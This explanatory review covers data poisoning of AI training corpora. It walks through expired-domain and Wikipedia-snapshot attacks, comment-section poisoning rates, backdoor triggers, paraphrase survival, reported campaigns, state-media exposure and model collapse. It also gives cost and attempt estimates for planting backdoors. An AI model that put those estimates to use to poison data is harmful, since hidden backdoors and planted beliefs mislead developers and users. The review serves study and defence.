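Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured two routes for poisoning training data. The first affects collections of captioned images such as LAION-400M, which lists the web addresses and captions of 408 million images but does not include the images, so each developer downloads them later. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address.

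The researchers checked for expired domains in May and August 2022 and used domain prices from July 2023. In every collection they studied, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. Even on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired while the collection was being compiled, which took nearly a year.

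The researchers also bought six domains from each collection, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test whether such poisoning would work, they replaced some images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a version of CLIP on it. With 1,000 replacements per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the chosen wrong label to six of ten target images. In a second test, a safety filter that uses CLIP flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe.

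The second route is Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before copying stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

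Since 2023, six of the collections have started publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the most popular download tool can check it. But the check is optional, and it can discard much of a collection. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the available images, most of which had probably just been resized or re-encoded. Three collections that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

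Language models are less exposed to expired domains because most of their training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and buying a domain later does not alter the archived copies. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus. According to Graf and colleagues, it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of all documents, which is still about 44,000 in a corpus of a billion.

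To check whether anyone had already exploited expired domains, Carlini and colleagues also searched for images that had changed on domains that had changed hands. In CC3M they found one such domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M they found no malicious case among the few thousand domains they sampled, but about 183 million images, or 45% of the collection, had changed within nine months of its release. Two developers who downloaded the dataset at different times could therefore train on noticeably different data even without an attack.

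### From a comment to a training document

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues measured the potential for poisoning through the comment sections of ordinary websites, which an attacker can use without owning a domain or editing an encyclopedia. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page has comments, that a planted comment survives when software converts the page to plain text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

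They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in stored pages with questions and answers of about 38 words, then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived extraction on 71.9% of the pages with comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

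0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives a slightly different figure, 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker would need about 250/0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
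| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Many of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so an attacker would post on only about 6,500 of them. However, in a larger count from the same archive, only 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the 190,000 would rise to over 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would raise it further, but the researchers could not observe them in stored pages.

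The calculation also combines two kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues measured survival with short, fluent comments, while the threshold of 250 comes from much longer documents that contained runs of gibberish. A page with one planted comment may have much less effect on a model than a whole poisoned document. The 190,000 is therefore a better estimate of the work needed to place 250 comments than of the work needed to change a model.

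The filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not significantly more often than pages with planted comments. The researchers also had a language model rewrite rejected comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. A developer who keeps languages other than English would lose fewer poisoned pages, because the language filter removed about 60% of those that reached it. All these rates come from one set of filters, and a company's private pipeline may be stricter or more lenient.

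### Why advertisements fail and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found that online advertising, which also lets outsiders put text on other people's pages, does not work as a route into training data. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs any code, and most advertisements load only when that code runs. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

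The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it consisted of automatic topic links and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 300 poisoned pages for each of four attacks, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph.

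| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

The content of the harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, though the trigger usually did not. Rewriting therefore works well against backdoors that depend on an exact string, but much less well against false claims. The surviving claims may still do little harm, since claims without speaker labels had almost no effect on the larger models after instruction tuning.

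Their proposed defences focus on where text came from. Developers could remove comments before extraction or filter them separately from the main article. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders have added. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post and flag repetitive comments. Because 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, stronger default settings there could protect much of the web. However, removing all comments would change the training distribution, since a model would see less informal writing by ordinary people.

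### Reported campaigns

News reports use "poisoning" for several different things. A chatbot with live search fetches web pages when a user asks a question and adds them to its input. A false page can change the answer within hours, but the model's weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the page disappears or the search engine stops finding it. Poisoned training data changes the weights, so deleting the page after training does not undo the change.

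| Case | What the planted material affected | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Conversations with a chatbot designed to learn from users | Output changed, but Microsoft did not explain the mechanism |
| Warfarin doses, 2018 | A research dataset | Shown in the researchers' own models |
| Pravda network, 2014–2025 | Wikipedia and other web pages, possibly training data | Not shown |
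| Poison Fountain, January 2026 | Aimed at training data | Not shown |
| Invented hot-dog contest, February 2026 | Almost certainly live search | Not shown |
| Promotional posts on Reddit, June 2026 | Aimed at chatbots' answers, probably through live search | Not shown |
| False report of Donald Trump's death, June 2026 | Probably live search | Not shown |

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four "real-world" cases, but two of them are research demonstrations. One is the work on expired domains and Wikipedia. The other altered the training data of models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, though no patient received a wrong dose.

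Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users coordinated to send it racist and inflammatory messages. Tay soon began producing similar messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. The company said that the attack had exploited a vulnerability but never described the vulnerability, so it is unclear how much of Tay's behaviour came from changes to the model and how much from the conversations it was responding to.

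The Pravda network is a group of more than 180 websites that spread pro-Russian stories. In a memorandum, Hershkovitz cites investigations that found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. Hershkovitz concludes that the network "successfully poisons AI training data", but the evidence is that the links exist and that chatbots gave no warning when asked about the network's content. This doesn't show whether the content reached the chatbots through training or live search. A direct test would compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

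Developers can act on the risk before anyone has done that test. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed domains known for disinformation and filtered Russian-language pages by topic. They argue that because Russian law suppresses some views, pages on the filtered topics over-represent the state's position. This would be a distribution shift even if no website were trying to influence a model.

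Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, openly targets training data. Futurism reports that it asks website owners to include hidden links to faulty computer code, in the hope that AI companies' crawlers will collect the code. Its organisers reportedly work for major US AI companies and regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. Nobody has shown how many sites took part or whether any of the code passed a company's filters. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that filtering makes large commercial models hard to poison, but suggests that systems in hospitals and banks may be easier targets because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

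Most of the other reports from 2026 probably involve live search. In February, Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quoted a journalist who had published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for a company to have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model, so the chatbots probably found the page through live search, despite the article's title.

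The same reasoning applies to a Reddit group that invents news stories to mislead AI systems. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary temporarily repeated the claim. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the error to poisoned training data. But the entry dates from June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death, and a search summary normally draws on current pages. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts satire.

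Companies have a commercial reason to try the same thing. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a biohacking community on Reddit said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. An experiment described in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* suggests that this can work. Researchers added a sentence recommending a restaurant to the end of a Reddit comment, and a model then recommended the restaurant and linked to the post. The researchers did not publish the altered comments because they considered it unethical to pollute the live web.

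Posts written for live search can still enter a later training set if a crawler saves them. To find out whether a false answer came from search or from training data, a developer could ask the same question with search turned off, or ask an older model whose training data ends before the post appeared. If the model repeats the claim only when search is on, the training data is probably not the cause.

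### Why few confirmed cases prove little

None of these reports identifies a commercial language model that behaves differently because someone poisoned its pretraining data. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, its creator has no reason to announce it, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

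If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of ten such attacks would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Nobody knows the real chance, so we cannot estimate the number of attacks from the number of reports. The reports are also biased towards campaigns like the Reddit group's, whose members wanted people to notice.

Measurements of exposure have a different weakness, because they do not measure how poisoned pages affect a model. A poisoned page may be too rare to matter, contradict many clean pages, or lose its influence in post-training.

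### State media in training data

State media is one of the few kinds of web content for which researchers have measured both models' exposure to it and its effect on them. Governments mostly publish it for human readers, so it is not necessarily poison. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open corpus made from Common Crawl, for pages from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets.

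In English, state media pages made up only 0.36% of the corpus in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, with the rest coming from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Much of the recent change happened because independent outlets blocked crawlers, which cut their page count several-fold, while the number of pages from controlled outlets changed much less. The training distribution can therefore shift towards government-controlled outlets even if nobody adds pages. The percentages depend on how the researchers classify outlets. They applied labels from 2025 to every year, and labels from 2022 give a rise from 33% to 82%.

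The shares are much larger in languages with little web text. State media accounts for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and controlled outlets supply 58.5% of those, or about a tenth of all Uyghur text in the corpus. Graf and colleagues warn that deliberate poison could also reach a high share more easily in such languages. A high share probably matters more for planted beliefs than for rare triggers.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared countries and found that language models gave more favourable answers about a government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Other differences between languages could contribute to this correlation. Li and colleagues report that the same study also found Chinese state-coordinated media in training corpora, and that further pretraining on this media made models more favourable towards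 the Chinese government. That experiment supports a causal effect of the text, but it does not show how much of a commercial model's answer comes from state media. Waight and colleagues did find, however, that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English.

### Contamination by machine-generated text

Text written by AI models also enters training sets, usually without any intention to harm a model. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, review what happens when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. They describe the training data in round t as

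Dₜ = (1 − λₜ)D₀ + λₜpₜ,

where D₀ is the distribution of human data, pₜ is the distribution of the current model's output, and λₜ is the share of machine-generated data. This has the same form as Huber's contamination model. The difference is that an attacker chooses the contaminating distribution to cause a particular behaviour, while here it is an imperfect copy of the clean one.

Model-generated text tends to lose rare content found in the training data. Models overproduce common patterns, and many text-generation settings make unlikely words even rarer. The next model trained on this text then has fewer rare examples to learn from. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse.

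An invented example shows why keeping human data matters. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of human text, and each model produces it half as often as it appeared in that model's training data. If every new model trains only on the previous model's output, the dialect's share falls to about 0.03% after five rounds. If 80% of the training data is always human text, the share settles at about 0.89%. If only 20% is human, the share settles at about 0.33%.

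Real models are less regular than this, and the studies Xie and Hu review disagree on how much synthetic data is safe. Some find that even a small proportion can start a collapse, while others find that training stays stable as long as the share of real data is high enough. Xie and Hu report that collapse is inevitable when a model trains only on synthetic data, and that performance on rare cases deteriorates early.

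Poison usually adds a rare pattern to the data, whereas this kind of contamination removes rare patterns. A developer can check for model collapse by measuring the variety of a model's output and its accuracy on uncommon subjects, but neither measurement would reveal a well-made backdoor. Keeping human text dated before AI output became common helps with collapse because it preserves the rare content. If no attacker had tampered with it, that text could also serve as the clean reference set that many poison detectors need.

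Machine-generated text can also carry a planted trait. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a model that preferred owls produced data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on those data acquired the same preference. Filtering the data did not prevent this. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, which limits how far a trait could spread across the web this way. A developer is still exposed when training a new model on the output of a poisoned model that shares its base model.
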